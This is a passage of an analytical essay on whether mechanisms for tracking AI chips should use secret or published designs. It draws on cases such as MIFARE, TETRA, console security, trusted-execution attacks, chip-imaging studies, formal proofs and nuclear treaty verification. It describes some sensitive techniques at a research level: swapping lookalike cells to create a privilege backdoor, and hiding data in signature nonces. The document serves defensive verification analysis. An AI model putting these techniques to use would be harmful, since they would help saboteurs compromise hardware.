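Philips introduced the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for bus fares and door locks, in 1994 and kept its cipher secret. The cipher stayed undisclosed for 14 years and across more than a billion units. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* describes how Nohl, Evans and colleagues then recovered it from the chip. Professionals would have charged $100,000 to $500,000 for such work, according to the University of Virginia (2008), but the team needed only about $1,000 worth of equipment. The team encountered no tamper protection, so the case is weak evidence about chips that have it.

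Some people had learned the secret earlier. Dutch researchers pointed out that clones of the chip had been on sale since 2004 (SecureIDNews, *Dutch researchers publish Mifare hack*), so at least one other manufacturer had understood the design within ten years. The first public team described its success at a conference in December 2007 but held back some details. Even so, a second team, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, had the cipher by March 2008, according to a timeline in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008).

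NXP, the Philips spin-off that by then made the card, asked a Dutch court to stop the second team from publishing. The judge refused on 18 July 2008 (Radboud University, *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*). The Netherlands was then introducing a $3 billion transit system that used the card, with readers in thousands of places. Nohl (2008) concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run, while the lack of peer review hurts later. Obscurity had protected this card for quite a long time, but review found serious flaws that made it even weaker than its short key implied. Even so, customers were slow to abandon the card. Meijer and Verdult (2015), in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*, still called it the world's most widely deployed contactless smartcard.

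Carlo Meijer later helped expose ciphers that had stayed secret even longer, those of TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in more than 100 countries. The European standards body ETSI issued the standard in 1995 and let manufacturers see the ciphers only under strict confidentiality agreements. Kim Zetter reported for Wired in July 2023 that Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of the Dutch company Midnight Blue bought an ordinary TETRA radio and took four months to extract its ciphers. They had told the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and waited a year and a half before going public, so that users could prepare.

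The secrecy had hidden a deliberate weakness. One cipher, TEA1, nominally had an 80-bit key, but its effective strength was only 32 bits, and the researchers could break it on an ordinary laptop in under a minute. They called this a backdoor. ETSI rejected the word and said that export rules had determined the cipher's strength. Police forces and power grid operators had bought TEA1 radios without being able to find out how weak the encryption was, and a rival state would fear the same problem with a sealed American device.

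The researchers found no comparable weakness in TEA2, the cipher that most European police forces use. It lost its secrecy at the same time but stayed in service, as Kerckhoffs's principle would predict for a sound design. ETSI originally planned to keep its replacement ciphers secret too, but in October 2023 it decided to publish both the old and new ciphers, and it did so in 2024.

### Protections that lasted

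Game consoles are a good place to look for hidden designs that have lasted, because their makers sell them to millions of potential attackers and want the protection to hold for years. The results vary widely. Nintendo launched the Switch, which runs on an Nvidia chip, in March 2017. By April 2018 hobbyists had published a flaw in its start-up code. Because that code is permanently built into the chip, Nintendo could correct the flaw only in newly made consoles.

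Microsoft did much better with the Xbox One, which it launched in November 2013. Nobody publicly broke its security processor for more than 12 years, until the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on the earliest model in early 2026. Microsoft had already replaced the console with a new generation in 2020. If an AI chip stays worth smuggling for three years, security that held out as long as the Xbox One's would cover that whole period.

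The Xbox One is weaker evidence for design secrecy in particular, because Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained much of its security design in a public talk in 2019 and the console went unbroken for years afterwards. Chen said the aim was to make an attack cost more than about ten games, or $600. A smuggler with a $37,000 chip could afford to spend about 60 times as much.

Xbox owners also had less reason to attack. From 2016 Microsoft let them run their own software in a special mode, and most of the console's games also came out on PCs. Sony's PlayStation 3 suggests that this matters, because it resisted attack for more than three years while owners could install Linux on it. After one hacker found a partial break, Sony withdrew that option in April 2010, and others published a complete break within about nine months. Anderson describes a similar case from the early 1990s, when Sky TV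 encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, and they put considerable energy into breaking the system.

### How these cases may mislead

The table shows how many years passed before someone capable tried to extract each design and made the result public. TETRA's ciphers stayed hidden for about 26 years, but extracting them took three people four months. An intelligence service that had done the same in 2005 would have told nobody, and neither would a smuggling ring. The designs may therefore have stayed secret for less time from the attackers who matter most.

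The selection is also biased in the other direction, since most of the famous hidden designs are ones that were broken. Researchers publish successful attacks but seldom write up failed ones, and governments do not reveal which of their anti-tamper measures worked.

None of these cases separates the effect of secrecy from that of the other protections, either. To measure what secrecy adds, somebody would have to compare open and closed versions of the same product. Anderson called for studies of software that had split in this way.

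The mining limiter and the Switch's protections are probably the best guides to AI chips, because many skilled people wanted to bypass both from the first day. They lasted between a few weeks and 14 months. Smugglers have more money at stake than miners or gamers had, but an AI chip maker could also afford much better physical protection than Nvidia gave a $329 graphics card. It seems reasonable to guess that the whole mechanism would delay smugglers by several months to two years. Hiding the design would account for only part of that delay.

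### Published designs have fallen too

Open designs have failed too. Intel and AMD sell server processors with protected modes meant to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. Both companies document these modes at length, and AMD has published the source code of its security firmware. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these modes.

Battering RAM, by Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues, required brief physical access to the server and about $50 of hardware. WireTap and TEE.fail, by overlapping teams from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere, each required physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. TEE.fail worked against the newest generation, which had been on sale for only a few years. It also let the team forge evidence that a job was running under the protection of Nvidia's confidential computing, without extracting a key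 from the Nvidia chip. Smugglers would have a strong motive to forge such evidence.

Good documentation arguably shortened the researchers' work, which is a point in favor of secrecy. But Intel and AMD had left out strong physical protection to keep memory fast and cheap, and secrecy would not have added it. Both companies said before and after the research that these modes did not protect against attacks of this kind, so customers who read the documents knew about the gap. Buyers of TEA1 radios had no such warning. Makers of chip security mechanisms cannot declare physical attacks out of scope in the same way, because smugglers have physical possession of the chips.

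### What AI changes

By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a task that used to take teams of volunteers years. On 15 October decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

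Decompiling games suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original, as TechSpot points out in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). An agent can therefore make thousands of attempts without a person judging each one.

This carries over well to firmware, which is also compiled from source code. Once attackers have a readable copy, hiding the source probably delays them by only days or weeks. In Anderson's terms, AI brings λ for firmware close to 1. If the maker encrypts the firmware so that only the chip can read it, the delay depends on how long attackers take to extract it from the chip. Attackers who rebuild the source must still find a flaw in it, and sound firmware would stay sound even if everyone had read it.

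AI also helps the maker, who can give it the original source code and design notes. But after production the silicon stays the same while the attackers' tools improve. A chip designed with the help of 2026 models may still be in use in 2030, when smugglers will attack it with that year's models.

Silicon is harder for AI to penetrate, because attackers must recover the circuit in a laboratory before software can analyse it. The MIFARE chip measured about one square millimetre, and its cipher took up the equivalent of about 400 logic gates. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors, which are far smaller than those on the MIFARE chip. An attacker would need to recover only the root of trust, a small part of the chip, but would still need much better equipment than $1,000 could buy.

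On the smartcard scale, hiding the design added 4 points to the laser attack's score, 2 of them because the attacker needed experts in a second field. As a rough estimate, replacing those experts with AI would lower the total from 28 to 26, which is still rated Moderate.

AI would save more time on a project that was mostly analysis. Suppose recovering the hidden circuit design of a root of trust took four months of laboratory work and eight months of analysis to work out what the circuits did. If AI cut the analysis to a week, hiding the design would delay attackers by a little over four months instead of a year.

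## Whether a rival can check that the chip matches the published design

A published design reassures a rival state only if the chip in the rack matches it. Someone could add a backdoor at any of the several steps between the design and the finished chip.

Engineers write a specification of what the chip should do, then source code describing circuits that do it. Design software turns the code into a list of logic gates and then into a layout, a map of the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The factory makes the chip, a server maker installs it, and the chip loads its firmware each time it starts.

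| Step | What someone could slip in | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to source code | A function that the specification does not mention | Read the code, test it, or prove statements about it |
| Source code to layout | Extra gates, added by an engineer or by the design software | Repeat the conversion, or prove that both versions behave alike |
| Layout to chip | Added or replaced gates | Strip sample chips, image them and compare |
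| Chip to server | A different chip, or a genuine root of trust that controls nothing | Choose samples at random, seal shipments and trace the wiring |
| Firmware source to running firmware | Altered firmware that reports itself as genuine | Compile the source again and compare; examine the start-up memory |

Repeating the conversion from source code to layout can be difficult. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that design software may give a different result on each run and can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a modern chip. A root of trust would need far fewer cores. A rival could instead extract the circuit from the layout and have a computer prove that it behaves as the source code says. Chip companies routinely run such proofs to catch their own mistakes.

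### What a proof can rule out

A machine-checked proof can rule out a hidden trigger that testing would never find, such as one that shuts the chip down when it receives one particular 128-bit number. The proof treats the incoming number as an unknown, *x*, and covers every path that the design allows. The statement to prove might be that for every *x* the chip returns a signature and keeps running. If any line of the source code shuts the chip down when *x* equals a fixed value, that statement is false, so nobody can prove it.

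The rival can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it, whether a person or an AI. A proof checker is a small program that confirms that each step follows from the ones before, and the rival can run it on its own computers or write its own version. In the blog post *Prediction*, computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

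Until recently, the main obstacle was the amount of work a proof required. The proof for seL4, the operating-system core that Aarne and Petrie would like to build on, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, took about three person-years. Few companies would put that much work into firmware they rewrite every year or two.

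AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. They are 900 times as long as the seL4 proof but establish much less about each program. A typical one shows that a single-threaded test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the code meets its specification.

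Anthropic worked on the compiled code, which is what a processor runs. A rival that has a proof about the compiled firmware does not need to match that firmware to its source code, the step that held up the British inspectors of Huawei's equipment.

However, a proof rules out only the flaws that its statement covers. A program proven to follow the Dual_EC_DRBG standard exactly would still have had the weakness, because the weakness was in the standard. Similarly, a chip proven free of memory errors could still leak its key through the random numbers in its signatures. To rule that out, the states would have to agree on a stronger statement, such as that the chip's only output is a signature and that each message has only one valid signature. AI can help draft such statements, but each state has to decide for itself whether they cover everything it fears.

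A proof also covers only what its model of the hardware includes. If the model describes only ones and zeros, the proof cannot show whether the chip's power draw reveals its key, or whether a laser pulse would make the chip skip an instruction. And a proof about the design cannot show whether the factory followed it.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

A proof or a review needs a published design, and two good ones exist for roots of trust. One is OpenTitan, announced by Google in 2019 and run by lowRISC, a British non-profit. Anyone can read and reuse its tests and the source code for its circuits and firmware. OpenTitan began as a design for a separate security chip that sits beside the main processor and checks the processor's firmware. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, started producing such a chip in 2025.

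Caliptra is a block of circuitry built into a larger processor. It holds the secret from which the chip derives its identity keys, measures the firmware at start-up and signs the measurements. These functions cover most of what location verification needs from a root of trust. Nvidia helped found the project, but its H100, launched the same year, relies on Nvidia's own closed security processors.

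Either design would save a group of states years of work on a guarantee processor, but neither is fully open. The source code covers the digital logic, but each manufacturer supplies its own memory, fuses for storing secrets and often random noise source, and usually keeps these designs private. A saboteur who wanted to make the chip's signatures predictable would tamper with the noise source first.

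An open root of trust also proves little about the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that it might be a decoy. A processor could contain a perfect copy of Caliptra that signs whatever the rest of the chip sends it, while a second, undocumented circuit controls which firmware runs. An inspector would have to trace the wires that leave the block and confirm that nothing can start without it.

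### Comparing real chips with their layouts

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find small changes in real chips, and reported the work in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. The team had both the chips and their layouts because Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had a factory make them. Each chip came from a different manufacturing generation (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres), and the circuits are smaller in each newer generation.

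Nobody could add a backdoor to a finished chip, so Moos changed the layouts instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch between chip and layout. A chip's logic consists of standard cells, small blocks that each perform one simple operation, with filler cells in the gaps. Moos made ten changes to each layout. In four places the layout showed only filler where the chip had a working cell, and in six it showed a different working cell from the one on the chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the colleagues who searched for the changes did not know where the changes were or exactly what to look for.

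The searchers went through four steps:

1. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until they reached the lowest layer, where the cells are.
2. They took several thousand images of that layer with a scanning electron microscope and stitched them together.
3. They lined the result up with the layout and cut out an image of each cell.
4. Their software looked for metal contacts where the layout showed only filler, and compared every other cell with a reference image of its type.

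| Generation | Cells | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

They found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. The three changes they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. A person could check 517 flagged cells in a day or two, so the false alarms were only a nuisance. Puschner told the university that the results gave cause for "cautious optimism", and the team expected a clean room and a better microscope to help. Improved software has since found the three missing changes in the same images,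 but it raises more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

Moos put the changes at random positions, but a saboteur would choose more carefully. Some cells with opposite functions look the same from the back. The 28-nanometre chip's cell library has five such pairs. In most of them, one cell is an inverter, which flips a signal, and the other is a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. Swapping just two such cells in Ibex, a small open-source processor, would make it treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read its secrets. Sharper images of the contacts would not reveal the swap, because the contacts are in identical places.

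Designers can prevent this by leaving out the lookalike cells. Any substitute then looks different from every cell that belongs in the design. For the 28-nanometre processor, this would worsen area, speed and power by less than 0.05 percent. But designers have to make this choice before production, and a company that wants to keep its circuits secret may prefer to include lookalike cells. Some chipmakers already use them to make reverse engineering harder, which would also make inspection harder.

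A factory can also alter a chip while every shape on it still matches the layout. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to alter a transistor by changing only the impurities in its silicon. Other researchers showed the following year that a suitable microscope can detect this, but checking for it adds another slow examination.

Designing a layout that a saboteur cannot exploit is also hard. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, working in four teams, tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts looked for ways to insert backdoors. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses the experts could exploit.

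In their imaging study, Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout has no backdoors and that the danger comes from the factory or from transport. A Chinese host, however, mainly suspects the American designer. Imaging can show that the chip matches the published layout, but the host still needs reviews and proofs to judge the layout itself.

### How far this is from an AI chip

Nvidia's H100 has about 850 times the area that the team imaged on its 28-nanometre chip, and the H100's circuits are several manufacturing generations smaller. At the team's pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image the whole chip. If the smaller circuits required images twice as sharp, each square millimetre would need four times as many pixels, and imaging would take 14 years.

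The number of false alarms would also grow. The 28-nanometre chip produced about one for every 4,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce roughly 245,000. That is far too many to check by hand, though AI could probably sort most of them.

The team also imaged only the lowest layer, and a saboteur could alter the wiring above it. Baker and colleagues mention chips with up to 100 layers. To save time, they suggest stripping many copies of the chip, each to a different layer, and imaging them all at once. This takes more chips and microscopes, but a government could buy them.

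Inspectors would save much more time by examining only the root of trust. If it took up one square millimetre, imaging its lowest layer at the sharper setting would take one microscope about six days, and a block of 100,000 cells would produce around 25 false alarms. Inspectors would still have to trace the root of trust's connections into the rest of the chip to make sure it was not a decoy.

This affects which mechanisms a rival could accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, compares a single guarantee processor with a proposal to scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The scattered blocks are harder for a smuggler to disable, because he has to defeat them all, but an inspector would have to examine almost the whole chip to find and check them. A separate guarantee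 processor is the easiest to image, and its makers might be able to use an older process with larger circuits, if it could still keep up with the AI chip's traffic.

### Examining one device in a thousand

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest randomly selecting about one in 1,000 finished devices. Inspectors would feed each one strange inputs, try to open it to see whether it erases its keys, and image the chip inside.

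Suppose inspectors examine a fraction *p* of all devices and a saboteur has altered *n* of them. Each altered device escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote but call it the probability of "none being sampled". It is the probability of catching at least one altered device, and their figure of 63 percent for 1,000 altered devices is correct for that probability.

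They would also let inspectors save money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors image one in ten of those, they check only one in 10,000 devices overall for backdoors that only imaging can reveal.

| Altered devices | Chance of catching at least one, if inspectors image one in 1,000 | If they image one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

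These figures assume inspectors recognise every altered chip they look at. If they recognised only 70 percent, the share of changes the imaging team found at 28 nanometres, the chance of catching a saboteur with 1,000 altered devices at the higher sampling rate would fall from 63 to 50 percent. A backdoor that changes several cells would give inspectors more than one chance to notice it.

These odds depend on how many altered devices a cheat needs. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state would need many to evade limits on training AI models, and sampling works well against that. Smuggling a powerful model out of a protected data centre might take only one altered device, and a sample of one in 1,000 would miss it 99.9 percent of the time. Inspectors would have to examine about one device in 34 to have a 95 percent chance of catching a saboteur who had altered 100.

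The host's worry about a backdoor is easier to test by sampling, at least if the backdoor is in the design or in the masks the factory uses to print every chip. Every chip then has the backdoor, so the host needs to examine only one, but the backdoor is hard to recognise.

However, a designer might alter only the chips sent to one country. A host can guard against this by choosing its samples from its own deliveries. Aarne and Petrie also propose giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody could predict where an altered batch would end up. They would let outside security researchers attack randomly chosen devices. In the factory, they propose using equipment that makes only the approved design unless an international body authorises a change, and having observers from each bloc on site.

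Sampling one device in 1,000 is affordable, since it costs a thousandth of the production run's value plus the laboratory work. A country with an advanced chip industry, such as China, could do that work itself, but smaller states would have to rely on someone else's laboratory.

### The firmware that actually runs

A chip that matches the published design can still run the wrong firmware. Attestation is supposed to reveal this by having each piece of firmware measure the next, but no other firmware measures the first piece. Baker and colleagues point out that malicious start-up code could therefore hide its own presence. The remedy is to strip sample chips and use a microscope to read the memory that holds the first piece, which is feasible if the piece is small and the factory wrote it permanently into the silicon.

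The server that checks an attestation compares the chip's measurements with a list of correct values, which normally comes from the designer. A host that distrusts the designer needs its own list. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could simulate a correct start-up together on equipment they trust and record the values.

The designer usually holds the key that signs firmware updates. The designer could sign a malicious update years after everyone had inspected the chip, and every chip would accept it. The rival would need a way to revoke that key.

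Attestation also shows only what the chip was running when it answered. A cheating host could load the approved firmware for each check and replace it afterwards. Baker and colleagues list several countermeasures, including randomly timed checks that demand a quick reply, electricity meters that would show interruptions, and a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. The counter is probably the most reliable, but it adds another circuit that both sides have to inspect.

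### What nobody has built yet

Baker and colleagues set out the research that states would need before they could rely on technical verification. These are the problems that concern hardware:

- Given images of a chip and the source code for its circuits, decide whether the two match.
- Develop thoroughly vetted open-source designs for secure start-up, for confidential computing and for tamper protection inside the chip.
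- Get those designs into leading AI chips.
- Build devices that can record the data passing between AI chips, or identify existing ones that would do.
- Build sensors that measure a data centre's activity from outside the chips, for example from their power use.
- Build tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers.
- Set up small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard, to analyse the evidence.

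The imaging study made progress on the first problem, but it started from a layout and used small chips from older generations. OpenTitan and Caliptra are a good start on the second problem. The third is up to companies whose customers mostly do not ask them to solve it.

The next three would reduce the need to inspect the AI chip. An inspector could buy monitoring devices from suppliers it trusts and attach them to chips it does not trust. The host would then have to check the devices for backdoors, but they could be much simpler than an AI chip and use parts that are easy to examine.

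According to Baker and colleagues, hardly anyone was working on most of the problems they listed as of early 2025. Computer security research usually assumes the buyer can trust someone, such as the designer or the factory. But a rival government might direct the designer, the factory, the cloud provider and the user to deceive the inspector together. Funders granted $4.1 million for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024 and announced another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware the next year.

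Building and deploying the hardware would also take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a mechanism that meters a chip's computing, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If they began in January 2027, such chips would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. AI could shorten the design work and the proofs, but data centres would still have to replace their old chips.

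## How nuclear arms control sought instruments both sides could trust

Engineers faced the same conflict in nuclear arms control, decades before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. An inspector needs an instrument on the host's territory to check a warhead or detect a forbidden test explosion. The inspector has to know that the instrument's readings are genuine, and the host has to know that it reveals nothing beyond what the treaty requires.

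Specialists call these two tests authentication and certification. In authentication, the inspector confirms that the device reports what it really measured and has no hidden switch that would let the host fake a result. In certification, the host confirms that the device cannot leak secrets, either on purpose or through a malfunction. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, stress that a device has to pass both at once. (Cryptographers use "authentication" more narrowly, for checking who sent a message and that nobody has changed it.)

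Only the side that knows a device's secret design can check it, so the device can pass either certification by the host or authentication by the inspector, but not both. In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visiting the United States could not examine warhead components directly, so their hosts showed them a green light on a radiation detector. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), one Russian replied that this proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. China would be both host and inspector for an American chip mechanism, and it could perform neither check if the design were secret.

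### Seismic stations that the host could read

In the early 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories worked on seismic stations to be placed in the Soviet Union to detect underground nuclear tests, in case Washington and Moscow agreed to ban them. The physical protection was fairly simple. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* describes sensors in a steel tube, set in a drill hole that engineers then fill with concrete. The assembly is so solid that the seismometers would probably detect any attempt to dig them out.

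The data were harder to protect. If the station sent unencrypted readings, the Soviets could replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day. Encryption would have prevented this, but the Soviets would not have accepted messages they could not read, because the Americans might have used them to send something other than seismic data. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, Simmons believes this was the first time anyone had needed to protect a message from forgery without hiding its contents.

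He and two colleagues found a compromise in 1972:

1. The station sends its readings unencrypted, so the host can read them immediately.
2. From the readings and a secret key, it computes a short code, called an authenticator, and attaches it.
3. The Americans, who have the same key, repeat the calculation and reject the message if the codes differ.
4. They then give the host the key, and the host repeats the calculation to confirm that the code contained nothing else.

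The Soviets could have forged a reading only by working out the key from a message and its code. The Americans could have smuggled out a message of their choice disguised as a code only by finding a key that turned the readings into exactly that code. Simmons points out that these are the same hard problem, so each side had the same reason to trust the system. The host still had to trust the code until it received the key. Using a new key for each short block of data could cut the wait to little more than a satellite signal's round trip.

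Public-key cryptography, which researchers first discussed openly a few years later, removed the wait. The station would encrypt its data with a secret key, which it would destroy if anyone tampered with the station. The Soviets would hold the matching public key, which could decrypt messages but not create them. They could read each message before letting it through.

The Americans also had to be able to convince others that the station's data was real. If they knew its secret key, they could forge data showing an explosion, and the Soviets could dismiss evidence of a real one as an American forgery. The designers considered combining secret contributions from each party into one key, but this made it hard to settle whose equipment to trust. They chose a chain of separate units instead. The host, the inspecting state and a neutral arbiter would each build one, with its own secret key, and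 all of them would share the public keys. If the host published its own secret key so that it could claim someone had forged a message, it still could not explain away the other two signatures.

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons concluded that each participant would need to trust only the part it had contributed, and that nobody would have to keep any data secret. He called this a complete technical solution. However, he assumed that the sensors reported accurately and that cheats could attack only the data, by forging, altering or resending it. Anderson adds that if one side builds the equipment, the other will suspect hidden functions. In several proposals, one side would therefore build multiple devices and let the other take some apart.

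Later projects also sought data that both sides could read. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key methods for the international network that monitors for nuclear tests. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes the Red Box, a device then under development that would let the host review and redact sensor data without making the inspector doubt the rest.

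### The subliminal channel

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without revealing their locations. According to Anderson, trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether it held a missile, sign that one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. The Americans would check that the sensor sent nothing else.

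Simmons noticed that the signature could carry a second, hidden message. Ten extra bits would have been enough to ruin the plan, because they could identify any one of 1,024 silos. He called this a subliminal channel, and in 1983 he explained it with a story about two prisoners. The warden carries their letters but reads every word, so they hide their escape plan in the part of each letter that proves who wrote it.

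Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the simplest version. The sender claims to have one secret key but really has two. The two keys encrypt a message differently, but the public key decrypts both results to the same message. The host decrypts what it receives, finds the message it expected and lets it through. An accomplice who knows both secret keys encrypts the message with each to see which one the sender used. One key means 0 and the other means 1, so each message carries one hidden bit.

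Signatures that use a random number have room for far more. In ECDSA, anyone who knows the secret key *x* can rearrange the signing equation given earlier to find the random number *k*:

*k* = (*h* + *x*·*r*) / *s*

The device can therefore use a hidden message as its "random" number *k*, and the accomplice, who must know the signing key, can read the message from the signature. Simmons demonstrated this with an older signature method of the same family. By 1998, he wrote, the most popular methods could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. A state that built the device could easily arrange for the accomplice to know the key.

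Anderson describes a method that works even if the accomplice does not know the key. The device tries one *k* after another until ten agreed bits of *r* match the hidden message, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

The United States never adopted the shuffling plan. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons blamed the cost, not the flaw he had found, and that the NSA thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. A later missile treaty used a check that needed no trusted device inside the silo. Anderson says the Russians could name 20 silos for the Americans to uncap so that Soviet satellites could see inside.

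The episode weakens the common argument that a host can safely accept a sealed device if it can read everything the device sends. American monitors could have read every message, verified every signature and still missed the silo numbers. To rule out a hidden message, the host has to know how the device makes each choice the rules leave open, or agree on rules that leave the device no choices.

### Instruments that show only yes or no

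Unlike earthquake recordings, measurements of a warhead are secret, because the energies of the gamma rays from its plutonium and uranium could reveal how it is made. Since the inspector can't see the data, engineers have turned to information barriers, which take the measurement, compare it with an agreed standard and show only whether the object passed.

The standard can take two forms. With the attribute method, the device checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains a minimum amount of plutonium. With the template method, it compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors watched the host remove from a missile they had picked at random. Templates allow simpler detectors and measurements that take minutes instead of hours, but the recording is itself secret and somebody has to store it.

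American laboratories have worked on such devices since the late 1980s, and many became complicated. One system, built for talks between the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, needed five computers. Its successor ran Windows XP, so an inspector authenticating it would have had to examine a commercial operating system with tens of millions of lines of code.

The problem is worse after the measurement, when the inspector may want to take the device apart to confirm that it was the one both sides had agreed on. By then the device has handled secret data, so the host has good reason to refuse. Kütt and Glaser wrote that, as of 2019, thirty years of research had not produced a device that a host would allow near a real warhead and whose result an inspector would confidently believe.

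### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working together on how to verify the dismantling of a warhead. They invented a nuclear-armed country, Torland, and a country without nuclear weapons, Luvania, and acted out inspections between them. In 2008 and 2009 Norway played Torland and British inspectors visited, first to learn the site and then to watch the dismantling of a mock weapon. The two countries swapped roles in 2010. Slides from Japan's atomic energy agency list these roles (JAEA 2016).

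Norwegian laboratories and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment jointly designed the information barrier's hardware and software, planning for authentication from the start. The first version was built to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for weapon material. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that this substitute let the two teams discuss every technical problem freely without spreading weapons knowledge.

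A later version measures the ratio of two kinds of plutonium and reports whether it is above an agreed threshold. It runs on batteries and uses parts that anyone can buy, including a simple 8-bit processor. The project published the device's software and circuit diagrams. In autumn 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. The team then improved its accuracy and tested the new analysis on standard samples in 2014.

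The two countries also had to settle who would bring the device to an inspection. According to a UK government presentation (2012), the host in the 2010 exercise would supply and operate it for security reasons, but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. Suppose a host brought ten units and had tampered with one. If the inspectors chose one at random for the inspection and took the other nine apart, the altered unit would have only a one-in-ten chance of being used. Otherwise, it would be among the nine taken apart. The host could give up those nine because they would never have been near a warhead.

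The inspectors had many other problems in the 2010 exercise and left without a suitable inspection plan. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the host, told to put security first, withheld the building's plans and described its purpose so vaguely that the two sides misunderstood each other. The inspectors could not identify the routes someone might use to remove material. The host also refused to explain how the weapon's container was made, so they could not judge whether their seals or the radiation detector would work on it. They knew too little about the room to rule out that the host might fool the detector from outside.

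This last problem would have remained even if the inspectors had known every circuit in the device. An open design shows how an instrument will process its input, but the host controls the surroundings that supply the input. Similarly, a host could give a guarantee processor false information about which chips are connected to it, even if the processor itself works as designed.

By 2015 the team was still working out how to interpret a pass or a fail when nobody knew what was in the container. In the laboratory, they could count the device's errors because they knew what was inside. The partners could also begin to trust each other more easily than rivals could, since Britain and Norway are allies and no real warhead was involved.

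### A processor that anyone can check

Alexander Glaser thinks the British–Norwegian device became too complicated. "Someone will add a bell and a whistle here or there", he told Princeton Engineering, until nobody completely understands the result. He and Moritz Kütt went the other way and built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. The detector works by the template method:

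1. Each gamma ray that hits a crystal produces a pulse of voltage, and the pulse's height shows the ray's energy.
2. The computer counts 262,144 pulses and sorts them by height into 256 channels. This takes two to three minutes.
3. It finds a known peak from thorium rods around the crystal and uses it to correct the energy scale.
4. It merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares the count in each bin, *M*, with the template's count, *T*.

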